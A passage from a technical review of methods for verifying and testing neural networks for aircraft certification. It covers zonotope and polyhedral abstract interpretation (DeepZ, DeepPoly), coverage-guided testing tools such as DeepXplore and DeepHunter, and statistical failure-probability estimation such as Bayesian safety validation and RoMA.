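### The two-neuron network again

DeepZ handles the two-neuron network as follows:

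1. The inputs are x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂.
2. The weighted sums are ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂, both between −2 and 2.
3. Both neurons are unstable, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. Their activations become 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ and 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄.
4. The output is the sum of the two, y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

The output therefore lies between −1 and 3. The two ε₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen in box arithmetic. DeepZ can prove that the output is at most 3.5, but box arithmetic cannot, because its upper bound is 4. The output is in fact at most 2.5, but DeepZ cannot prove this because its own upper bound is 3.

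The remaining error comes from the two new terms, ε₃ and ε₄, which DeepZ treats as free to vary although the inputs determine them in the real network. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both weighted sums are 1, so the true activations are 1 and the true output is 2. The parallelogram allows each activation to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, which permits an output of 3.

The zonotope's lower bound of −1 is looser than the box's 0 because the parallelogram includes negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. The cruder box method can therefore prove that the output is never negative, while DeepZ's rule cannot. A tool can run both and keep the tighter bound on each side, which gives a range of 0 to 3 here.

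### One pass instead of 2³⁰⁰ cases

DeepZ saves work because each unstable neuron adds one error term to the zonotope instead of doubling the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and 300 neurons, therefore needs at most 305 error terms. Pushing the zonotope through the layers takes roughly as many multiplications as running the network 306 times. On much larger networks, the error terms can fill memory and the bounds can become too loose to be useful.

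A property that DeepZ proves is just as certain as one that Reluplex proves. However, DeepZ cannot settle every property, and when it returns "unknown" it does not provide a counterexample for the engineer to examine. This may be acceptable to someone who needs evidence about a network that Reluplex could never finish verifying, but only if DeepZ proves a large enough share of the true properties.

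### What DeepZ proved

Singh and colleagues tested local robustness on the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. MNIST contains handwritten digits, on which DeepSafe had failed to prove any region safe, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels.

They trained the networks in three ways. Some had ordinary training. Others had adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered to fool it. A third group used DiffAI, a method from the same research group that makes abstract interpretation part of the training, so that the finished network is easier to prove robust. The results they report for the largest networks all come from DiffAI training:

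| Network | Images | Hidden neurons | ε | Share proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig | MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| ConvBig | MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| ConvBig | MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| Skip (residual) | MNIST | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| ConvSuper | MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| ConvBig | CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

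ConvSuper has almost 300 times as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network. Its layer sizes imply about 11 million weights, roughly a fifth as many as the stock version of Keypoint R-CNN. DeepZ took a little over two minutes per image on a 14-core processor.

The perturbations are much larger for the digits than for the CIFAR-10 images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 allows every pixel of a digit to change by about 25 of 255 steps. The CIFAR-10 value of 0.006 allows about one and a half steps, and even then DeepZ proved only half of the cases. Some of the unproved cases may still be robust.

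Larger perturbations also make DeepZ slower because they make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds an error term. On ConvBig, tripling ε from 0.1 to 0.3 more than tripled the average time.

DeepZ did not always verify smaller networks faster. On an adversarially trained, fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 neurons, it proved 95 per cent of cases at ε = 0.04. Its average time on networks of this type was up to 22 seconds, compared with 5 to 17 seconds on the much larger ConvBig for MNIST. On a DiffAI-trained convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, it proved 75 per cent of cases at ε = 0.01 and took at most three seconds on average.

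Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with earlier tools on a 610-neuron network. AI2 was slower and proved considerably less. Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear approximations, proved as much as DeepZ but took up to two and a half times as long. A fourth tool always ran out of time.

DeepZ's results depend partly on how the network was trained, which limits what they mean for an aircraft builder. On the small convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, DeepZ proved more cases after either kind of defensive training than after ordinary training, though adversarial training made little difference on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network. A company that fine-tunes a standard vision network without regard to verification therefore cannot assume it would get results like those for ConvSuper. It may have to design its networks with verification in mind, as Kuper and colleagues advised for exact solvers.

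### Other activation functions, and rounding

DeepZ supports convolutional and residual networks, and it has rules for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth activation functions that map any number into a fixed range. Durand and colleagues complained of verifiers limited to small feed-forward ReLU networks, but they were not referring to DeepZ, and the description does not fit it.

The rule for sigmoid, σ, again uses a parallelogram. Between l and u, the S-shaped curve is flattest at one end, so DeepZ uses the slope there as λ. A line with this slope through the left end of the curve stays below the curve, and one through the right end stays above it. The parallelogram between these lines has the least area of any that gives the correct smallest and largest output. For l = −2 and u = 2, λ is about 0.105, and the sigmoid lies within 0.171 of the line 0.5 + 0.105x. The same rule works for tanh.

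A smooth activation function is never exactly straight over any range, so nearly every neuron adds an error term, however small the perturbation. The results also varied more. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 neurons, DeepZ proved 82 per cent of cases at ε = 0.1 with sigmoid but only 33 per cent with tanh.

DeepZ also accounts for rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. DeepZ therefore stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds a margin for the order of operations. Its proofs then cover the network as a computer runs it, including rounding errors. Reluplex's program offered no such guarantee. The guarantee matters for certification because an aircraft computer may not add numbers in the same order as the workstation that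 produced the proof.

### DeepPoly

A year later, much of the same group published a successor, DeepPoly, in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019). DeepPoly combines intervals with polyhedra, which are flat-faced shapes that need not be symmetric. The smallest convex shape around an unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and below by the lines y = 0 and y = x. Keeping all three sides for every neuron takes a lot of computation, because each bound then requires solving a linear optimisation problem.

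DeepPoly keeps the upper line and only one of the lower lines, whichever encloses less area. To bound an output, it writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron there with its upper or lower line, and works backwards until only the inputs remain. For the two-neuron network, the upper lines give

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. With y = 0 as the lower line for both neurons, the output is at least 0.

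| Method | What it keeps for each neuron | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Smallest and largest value | 0 to 4 |
| DeepZ | Centre and shared error terms | −1 to 3 |
| DeepPoly | One upper line, one lower line and an interval | 0 to 3 |
| Exact | Every combination of active and inactive neurons | 0 to 2 |

Even the full triangle would leave the upper bound at 3. To prove that y is at most 2.5, a verifier has to analyze the two neurons together or split the problem into cases. Most leading tools now combine approximation with splitting. Marabou 2.0, for example, uses DeepPoly for the approximation.

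Singh and colleagues also applied DeepPoly to rotated digits. A rotation moves many pixels together, which is closer to how a landing camera's image changes than independent changes in brightness are.

### Zonotope tools in 2026

Several of the strongest current verifiers use zonotopes. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition and relies on several kinds of zonotope, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, came sixth. Zonotope analysis is also one of the methods in the runner-up, vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds much as DeepPoly does.

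PyRAT accepts recurrent networks and transformers as well as convolutional networks, and can add inequality constraints to a zonotope to remove parts that no real input reaches. It still offers proofs that account for rounding errors, but only on ordinary processors, and Lemesle and colleagues let users turn this protection off for speed. An engineer who wants the strictest guarantee therefore cannot use graphics chips, which make large networks much easier to verify. CORA can also verify a network that controls a moving system, such as a car that must keep a safe distance, and can use zonotopes to train networks to be more robust.

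Other researchers have extended the method. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to the errors from storing a network at lower precision, which engineers often do to fit a network onto a small computer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) aims to verify robustness across the input space instead of around one chosen image. *RAZeR* (2026) reduces the growing number of error terms by enclosing a zonotope in a somewhat looser one with fewer terms.

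Better software has also made the original methods faster. Avaljot Singh, Dushyant Bharadwaj and colleagues describe a system, Scepter, in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The team includes Gagandeep Singh, the first author of the DeepZ paper. Scepter works out in advance everything that depends only on a network's architecture, then reuses the result for each new set of weights or inputs. In exact arithmetic it computes the same bounds as the general program it replaces. On ordinary processors, it ran DeepZ on average 522 times faster than ERAN, an older analyser.

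With a time limit of 1,000 seconds on a single graphics chip, Scepter completed DeepZ on a ResNet18 image classifier with 558,000 neurons, more than six times as many as ConvSuper. DeepZ did not finish on the two largest networks in the study, ResNet50 (2.9 million neurons) and VGG-16 (13.6 million), but DeepPoly did. The stock Keypoint R-CNN is built around ResNet50, with further layers that find objects and mark points on them. Finishing a run means only that the tool computed bounds, which can be too loose to prove a given property.

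Language models are harder to verify with zonotopes in one respect, because they multiply activations by one another and a zonotope cannot represent those products exactly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA to verify parts of openly available language models. Like DeepZ, it encloses each nonlinear step in a linear approximation plus an error bound.

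## The case for testing guided by activations: DeepTest and DeepHunter

While the Zurich group looked for proofs that needed less computation, some software-testing researchers concluded that proof was out of reach for the networks people used, such as large image classifiers. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) wrote that no existing verifier scaled well to such networks. They proposed using a network's activations to guide a search for failures instead, but conceded that their tool "cannot provide any guarantee" that a network satisfies a safety property.

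DeepTest and DeepHunter use activations because random tests rarely produce unusual combinations of them. Suppose a network tells faces from cars, and one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Few test photographs contain a red nose, so testers may not notice that the network classifies a clown as a car. A tool that records which neurons its tests have left inactive can search for such an image deliberately.

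### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements that their tests have run. Pei and colleagues tried this on fifteen networks, and in every case ten random inputs ran 100 per cent of the code, because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. They therefore counted neurons instead. A test suite covers a neuron if at least one test pushes its activation above a threshold t, and

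neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / number of neurons.

With each layer's activations rescaled from 0 to 1 and t set at 0.75, the same number of random inputs covered at most about a third of a network's neurons. On three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they covered 1.5 per cent or less.

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how the measure works. With t = 0 and no rescaling, the input (0.2, 0.6) gives the hidden neurons weighted sums of 0.8 and −0.4. Only the first neuron is active, so coverage is 1/2. Adding the input (0.2, −0.6) activates the second neuron and raises coverage to 2/2. The output is 0.8 for both inputs, so an engineer checking that it stays below 1.5 would reach full coverage without finding a failure, even though the input (1, 0.5) produces an output of 2.

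Coverage also depends on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which coverage falls from 4/6 at a threshold of 0 to 1/6 at 0.75.

DeepXplore raises coverage and looks for failures at the same time. It needs several networks trained for the same task and an input to which they all give the same label, c. It picks one network j and one uncovered neuron n, then changes the input step by step to increase

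Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x),

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c, and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. The terms in F push network j away from the others, and the last term activates the neuron. The weights let DeepXplore calculate how each pixel affects this sum, and so which way to change it. Once the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image by hand. If all of them make the same mistake, DeepXplore misses it.

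From 2,000 starting photographs, DeepXplore found at least 1,969 disagreements for each of the three ImageNet classifiers. Pei and colleagues also ran it on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term. Including the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements in all three runs, from 871 to 776, 789 to 680 and 734 to 658. They consider this worthwhile because the images became more diverse, and a few different failures are more useful than many versions of the same one. However, they measure diversity as the average distance between the new images and the original, which does not show how much the new images differ from one another.

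### Finer criteria: DeepGauge

A single threshold records very little about a neuron. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, first run the training data through the network and note the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. They then define several coverage criteria, most of which use that range:

| Criterion | What the tests must do to cover a neuron fully |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of k equal sections of its training range |
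| Boundary coverage | Go below the range and also above it |
| Strong activation coverage | Go above the range |
| Top-k coverage | Put it among the k most active neurons in its layer at least once |

Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and we divide that range into k = 5 equal sections. Four tests give activations of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. The first three fall into two of the five sections, so the neuron's k-multisection coverage is 40 per cent. The fourth lies above the range, so it covers one of the neuron's two outer regions and counts as strong activation.

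Ma and colleagues expect defects both inside and outside the training range, but found that ordinary test images seldom reach the outside. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, 5,000 ordinary images covered 43 per cent of the sections with k = 1,000, but only 4.1 per cent of the outer regions. Adding versions of the images altered to fool the network raised the second figure to 11.5 per cent. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that higher coverage may improve the chance of finding defects. But the altered images were designed to cause errors, so the higher coverage they gave does not show that raising coverage produces images that fool the network.

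### DeepTest

DeepXplore needs several networks to compare, but a car or an aircraft may have only one. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested single networks that steer a car from camera images. Nobody can specify the correct steering angle for every possible image, but fog on a road should barely change the angle. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It lets them add fog to a photograph and compare the network's steering angle with the one the human driver chose on the clear road.

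DeepTest can change an image in nine ways: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. It accepts the new steering angle θₜ if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where θ̂ is the human driver's angle and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. A larger λ makes the rule more tolerant. Tian and colleagues mostly used λ = 5, which is generous. They scaled angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, and on that scale one of their networks, Chauffeur, had a mean squared error of 0.06. It therefore had to steer about 14 degrees away from the human driver before DeepTest counted a failure.

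DeepTest uses the activations when it combines changes. It applies two random changes to an image and keeps the new image if it activates neurons that no earlier image activated. It also records which changes worked and tries those first. Tian and colleagues ran this search on three networks that placed second, third and sixth in a competition held by the online school Udacity. They started from 100 photographs, which covered 46 per cent of the neurons in the convolutional part of Chauffeur, one of the three networks. Making single changes to the photographs produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75 per cent, while the guided search reached 88 per cent with 254 images.

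With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures:

| How DeepTest made the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Combined changes, guided by coverage | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| One simple change | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |

Tian and colleagues checked the reports by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. They also retrained Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy images, which cut its mean squared error on other foggy images from 0.18 to 0.10.

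Most of these failures are weak evidence for neuron coverage, because 87 per cent of them came from fog, rain and single changes, which a tester can apply without looking at activations. The guided search did produce failures at a high rate. It kept 1,339 images across the three networks, and if those are the images Tian and colleagues checked, about 61 per cent of them failed. But each image combined two changes, which may distort it more than a single change would, and the paper doesn't compare these failures with those from random pairs of changes.

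### DeepHunter

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, adapted a method called fuzzing, which has found thousands of bugs in ordinary software. A fuzzer makes random changes to inputs, runs the program, and keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code as starting points for further changes. DeepHunter does the same with images and activations:

1. It picks a batch of images from its pool, favouring batches it has seldom used.
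2. It changes images from the batch at random, and gives more attempts to those with more room left for change.
3. It runs the network. If an image's label has changed, DeepHunter reports a failure and sets the image aside.
4. It records the activations for the remaining images. If they raise coverage, the new batch joins the pool.

A change in the network's label is a failure only if the image still shows the same thing, so DeepHunter limits how it alters images. It can shift, scale, shear or rotate an image only once, because several such changes can leave it meaningless. It can adjust brightness, contrast, blur and noise repeatedly, provided that either very few pixels change or no pixel changes by more than a set amount. With these limits, the correct label is likely to stay the same, but nobody checks each image.

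Xie and colleagues tested seven networks: three for handwritten digits, two for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and two for ImageNet (MobileNet and ResNet-50). They started only from images the network labelled correctly. They ran the search for 24 hours on each network with each of six criteria, including a new one that counts how many neurons have been among the least active in their layer.

| Criterion guiding the search | Coverage of ResNet-50, start to end | Failures on ResNet-50 | Failures on all seven networks |
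|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 4.8% to 9.4% | 1,300 | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 23.9% to 51.6% | 8,100 | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.1% to 3.2% | 8,800 | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.1% to 3.8% | 8,800 | 49,400 |
| Most active neurons | 14.1% to 22.9% | 9,700 | 49,500 |
| Least active neurons | 13.7% to 20.6% | 8,600 | 54,200 |

DeepHunter clearly finds failures in large networks, but it is less clear that coverage is the reason. The k-multisection criterion gained the most coverage but led to fewer failures than four of the others. On one CIFAR-10 network, the search guided by plain neuron coverage found no failures. After 24 batches, no new image raised coverage, so DeepHunter kept making single changes to the images it already had. Xie and colleagues also don't report an unguided search, so we can't tell from their results how many failures random changes alone would have found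 in 24 hours.

The same tests also found errors caused by storing a network's weights at lower precision. None of the starting images revealed any, but on a ResNet-50 converted from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, DeepHunter's tests exposed between about 11,800 and 58,700, depending on the criterion.

### Large networks, but no guarantee

ResNet-50 is also at the core of Xwing's starting model, Keypoint R-CNN. DeepXplore and DeepHunter both read ResNet-50's activations without difficulty, because a network computes all its activations whenever it runs. Running VGG-16 once and calculating how each pixel affects the result took Pei and colleagues about 120 milliseconds per image on a single graphics chip. For running time on large image classifiers, these experiments are therefore evidence against Durand and colleagues' claim that tools with this kind of access do not scale.

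The neuron count used in testing is a simplification. Xie and colleagues count 94,059 neurons in ResNet-50, while the Scepter verification study counts 2.9 million. In a convolutional layer, each filter scans the whole image and produces a grid of activations. A verifier has to bound every value in the grid, whereas Tian and colleagues, for example, average the grid and treat it as one neuron. A filter that responds strongly to a small, distant runway could therefore have a low average and count as uncovered.

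If DeepHunter runs for 24 hours and finds no failures, that neither proves the network safe nor gives a failure rate. The 3/n rule for failure-free trials assumes that the trials are independent and represent real operation. DeepHunter's ImageNet tests all descend from 500 starting images, and each round depends on the ones before. A run without failures is therefore not evidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴, though engineers can use any failures DeepHunter does find to improve the network.

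### Does higher coverage find more failures?

A test run that finds no failures proves nothing by itself. High coverage would show that the search was thorough only if tests with higher coverage were better at finding failures, which several researchers doubt. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier studies credited coverage with failures that came from searching for misleading images. Such images appear throughout the fine divisions that the criteria create, while natural images are very sparse there. Another 2019 paper reached the conclusion stated in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

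Harel-Canada and colleagues carried out a larger test in 2020. They used eight networks, the largest with 563,210 neurons, for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and steering a car. They took two standard attacks and added a term that rewards spreading activation more evenly across a layer. This let them raise neuron coverage deliberately. By varying the settings they produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images, and then checked how coverage correlated with three qualities of a good suite:

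| Quality | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The images cause failures | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| The images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| The network's answers are spread evenly over the labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

In this experiment, raising coverage made a test suite worse more often than better. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, but they do not conclude that neuron coverage is useless. They note that they found a lack of correlation and did not establish a cause.

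There are two reasons not to read more into the result. They measured only the original neuron coverage, not DeepGauge's finer criteria. Also, an attack that must spread activation has less freedom to cause errors, so we should expect it to find fewer failures. DeepXplore showed the same trade-off when its coverage term was on. Coverage could still help an engineer choose among tests produced another way, though this is less than supporters of coverage-guided search claimed.

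### Newer criteria

One response has been to design better criteria. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, consider how important each neuron is to the network's decisions instead of counting all neurons equally. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen criteria published between 2017 and 2024.

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), from 2023, is one of the most prominent coverage criteria. It measures how the neurons in a layer vary together by summing the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons over the test suite. Unlike neuron coverage, it therefore distinguishes two neurons that are always active at the same time from two that vary independently.

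Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC violates basic principles of coverage. Adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. Measures of variation can easily break the first rule. If two tests give a neuron activations of 0 and 10, the variance is 25. Adding two tests with an activation of 5 reduces it to 12.5.

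In the most recent evaluation, *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested established and newer coverage criteria, including a version of NLC, on several types of transformer language model. They compared inputs that cause errors with inputs containing random noise, a control that the DeepGauge comparison lacked. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than the noisy ones, which suggests that coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. Using coverage to guide the search produced 4.56 per cent more misleading inputs according to the paper's abstract, but 3.35 per cent more according to its introduction.

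Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It rose with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and with the number of categories they came from in 30 of 33. An engineer testing a runway detector could use it to notice, for instance, that a thousand new approach images activate the network much as the old ones did. But Ren and colleagues did not test vision networks, and they warn that on large models the benefit may not justify the computation.

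### Coverage in DO-178C

Coverage appeals to safety engineers partly because aviation already relies on it. DO-178C requires structural coverage of code, with stricter requirements at higher assurance levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. For a warning that sounds when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, one pair of tests would keep the aircraft low and change only the gear.

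*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. But under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which code those tests did not run. If a statement was not run, they can find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. They cannot do this for an inactive neuron, because no requirement corresponds to it. DeepTest and DeepHunter also work in the opposite order, generating tests to raise coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that even code coverage may not correlate with finding defects. This matters less under DO-178C, where engineers use coverage to find gaps in tests they wrote from the requirements.

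In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues developed a closer equivalent of MC/DC that treats the neurons in one layer as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. In the basic version, two tests cover a pair of neurons if the earlier neuron switches on or off between them, the others in its layer don't switch, and the later neuron does. An ACAS Xu network has 12,500 such pairs between its hidden layers alone. Xie and colleagues wanted to include MC/DC in DeepHunter but left it out because it took too much computation on large networks. Usman, Sun and colleagues later built a tool, described in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), that measures MC/DC coverage alongside DeepGauge's criteria. They tried it on networks including TaxiNet, which helps an aircraft follow the centre line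 of a taxiway.

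## The case for testing from the outside

Guided tests can find failures, but a regulator also needs to know how often a network will fail in service. Durand and colleagues argue that engineers can estimate that rate directly, without looking inside the network.

### Reasons to leave the network closed

One of Durand and colleagues' arguments is that nobody could practically certify so many changing architectures one by one. They add that allowing only interpretable models would sacrifice performance, and possibly safety improvements. They accept that studying the inner layers helps developers find bugs, but consider it unnecessary for certification, which judges how the whole system performs. Engineers already qualify hardware this way. An altimeter, for example, has to give accurate readings across the temperatures and pressures it will encounter in flight.

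They also regard safety as a property of the whole system. In their design, the network only finds the runway in an image. Conventionally certified software then tracks the runway's corners from frame to frame, uses them to calculate the aircraft's position, and rejects results that change suddenly or don't match the expected runway. This is why the network's own ceiling is a fairly modest 10⁻⁴.

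Another advantage is that the tests can run on the program installed on the aircraft. Engineers convert a trained network before installing it on an aircraft computer, and the conversion may merge layers, remove some weights or store the rest at lower precision. A proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the converted one. Durand and colleagues also vary conditions that matter to a pilot, such as distance and weather. They point out that most verification methods consider noise in individual pixels, which can represent a sensor error but not a change in brightness or scale.

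Good results at two neighbouring test points are weaker evidence about the points between them for a neural network than for hardware. If an altimeter reads correctly at 10 degrees and at 20, it will almost certainly read correctly at 15, because physics makes its behaviour change gradually. A neural network can switch its answer after a change in its input too small for a person to see.

### Bayesian safety validation

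Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, describe the method that Durand and colleagues use. It looks for failures in a simulator and chooses each test in the light of the earlier ones:

1. Engineers describe the operational domain by a few parameters and give each combination of values, x, a probability p(x). For the runway detector, x consists of the glide slope (the angle of descent) and the distance to the runway.
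2. The flight simulator X-Plane draws the view from a chosen x, and the network processes the image. The result f(x) is 1 if the network misses the runway and 0 if it finds it.
3. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between known points, estimates the probability of failure f̂(x) at every untested x, together with an uncertainty σ̂(x). Moss and colleagues call this model the surrogate.
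4. The program uses the surrogate to pick three new test points, runs the network on them, and fits the surrogate again.
5. After the last round, it calculates the overall failure probability.

Each of the three new points has its own purpose:

| Purpose | Where the program places the test |
|---|---|
| Explore | Where σ̂(x) is largest, with more weight on likely conditions |
| Refine the boundary | Where f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ̂(x) is largest, with more weight on likely conditions |
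| Sample failures | At a random point in the predicted failure region, chosen in proportion to p(x) |

The product f̂(1 − f̂) is largest when f̂ is one half, which is where the surrogate places the boundary between success and failure. The extra weight on likely conditions fades over the rounds, so the search eventually covers unlikely conditions too. Moss and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out some of the purposes on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. With 90 tests and all three purposes, the estimate was off by 3.6 per cent on average. With boundary refinement alone, it was off by 94 per cent, because a search that never explores can find one region and miss the other.

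Since the search deliberately seeks out failures, the share of failed tests greatly exaggerates the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight, which compares how likely its conditions are in service, p(x), with how likely the search was to choose them, q(x):

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ).

Suppose one approach in a thousand is unusually steep. Engineers test 100 steep approaches, of which 50 fail, and 100 normal ones, of which none fail. A quarter of the tests fail, but the engineers weight each steep test by the share of steep approaches in real flights divided by their share in the tests, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 × 0.002/200 = 0.0005, or one approach in 2,000.

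If a network always gives the same answer to the same image, Moss and colleagues evaluate the surrogate instead of the network on a grid of 250,000 points and add up the probabilities of the points where the surrogate predicts a failure. This is very fast, but the final figure depends on predicted failures as well as observed ones.

With 999 tests, the method's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true failure probability on each of three artificial problems with known answers. On one of them, ordinary random sampling produced no usable estimate from 252,500 tests. The size of the network hardly matters, since it only has to run once per test, but the number of test parameters matters more. A grid with 500 values per parameter has 250,000 points for two parameters and about 10²⁷ for ten, so Moss and colleagues recommend other sampling methods for larger problems.

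### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues ran 999 tests on a prototype runway detector over 333 rounds. The network failed 571 of them, whereas random sampling of ordinary approaches would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure probability settled after just over 400 tests and ended at 5.8 × 10⁻³.

Durand and colleagues applied the method to their own Keypoint R-CNN detector, using the same two parameters. They deliberately stopped after 33 rounds, or 99 tests at three per round, and also report 5.8 × 10⁻³. This is 58 times the ceiling of 10⁻⁴. They wanted an example that fails the requirement so that they could show what an applicant might do next:

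- The applicant can restrict the operational domain. In the example, switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway would meet the ceiling.
- Developers can improve the network. They should learn only the general character of the failures, since training on the failed test images would spoil the test.
- Pilots can fly some of the test points to check the simulator and the surrogate against reality.

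Surprisingly, the two estimates match even though the papers make different assumptions about the approaches. Both centre the glide slope on 3 degrees, but Moss and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and Durand and colleagues use 0.3. About 4.6 per cent of approaches are more than one degree too steep or too shallow under the wider spread, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent under the narrower one. If a detector failed only on those approaches, the choice of spread would change its estimated failure rate about fiftyfold. Moss and colleagues warn that the result depends largely on these assumptions and suggest learning them from recorded flights.

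The estimate and the ceiling also differ in scope. The estimate is the chance that the detector misses the runway in one image from a random point on the approach. The ceiling applies to a whole approach, during which the aircraft passes through every distance and the camera takes many images. Engineers would have to decide how many images in a row the detector may miss, and measure how often it misses the runway in several images in a row, to convert one into the other.

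In 2023 both groups wrote that the method was supplementing the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft, but neither reported that the FAA had accepted the evidence. Durand and colleagues note that EASA considers an estimate of the failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

### RoMA: estimating the tail

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how often random changes to a single input alter the network's answer. Reluplex, from a paper with Katz as first author, determines whether any change of size at most ε alters it. RoMA's estimate is closer to what aviation rules require, and it suits unintended faults such as a scratched lens or a disturbed signal.

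RoMA needs only the network's outputs:

1. It makes many random changes to the input, typically thousands, each of size at most ε.
2. It runs the network on each changed input and records the highest confidence that the network gives to a wrong label.
3. It uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a standard formula, the Box–Cox transformation, and checks again.
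4. From the scores' mean m and standard deviation s, it calculates the probability that a score exceeds a threshold δ, which is 1 − Φ((δ − m)/s). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

For example, suppose the scores from 1,000 changed photographs have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and the network chooses a wrong label if the score exceeds 0.5. That threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA estimates that about three changes in ten million cause an error, even though none of the thousand scores came close to the threshold.

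This makes RoMA fast, but its answer depends on the normal distribution holding far beyond the observed scores. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation is also bell-shaped, but it gives a probability of about one in 9,000, some 400 times higher than the normal distribution gives. The Anderson–Darling test might well detect that difference with 1,000 scores, but that many scores contain little information about events much rarer than one in a thousand.

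### How well RoMA's estimates hold up

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with an exact method that keeps dividing the input region until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's figures were within one percentage point of the exact ones. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, and the exact method took between three and a half minutes and an hour.

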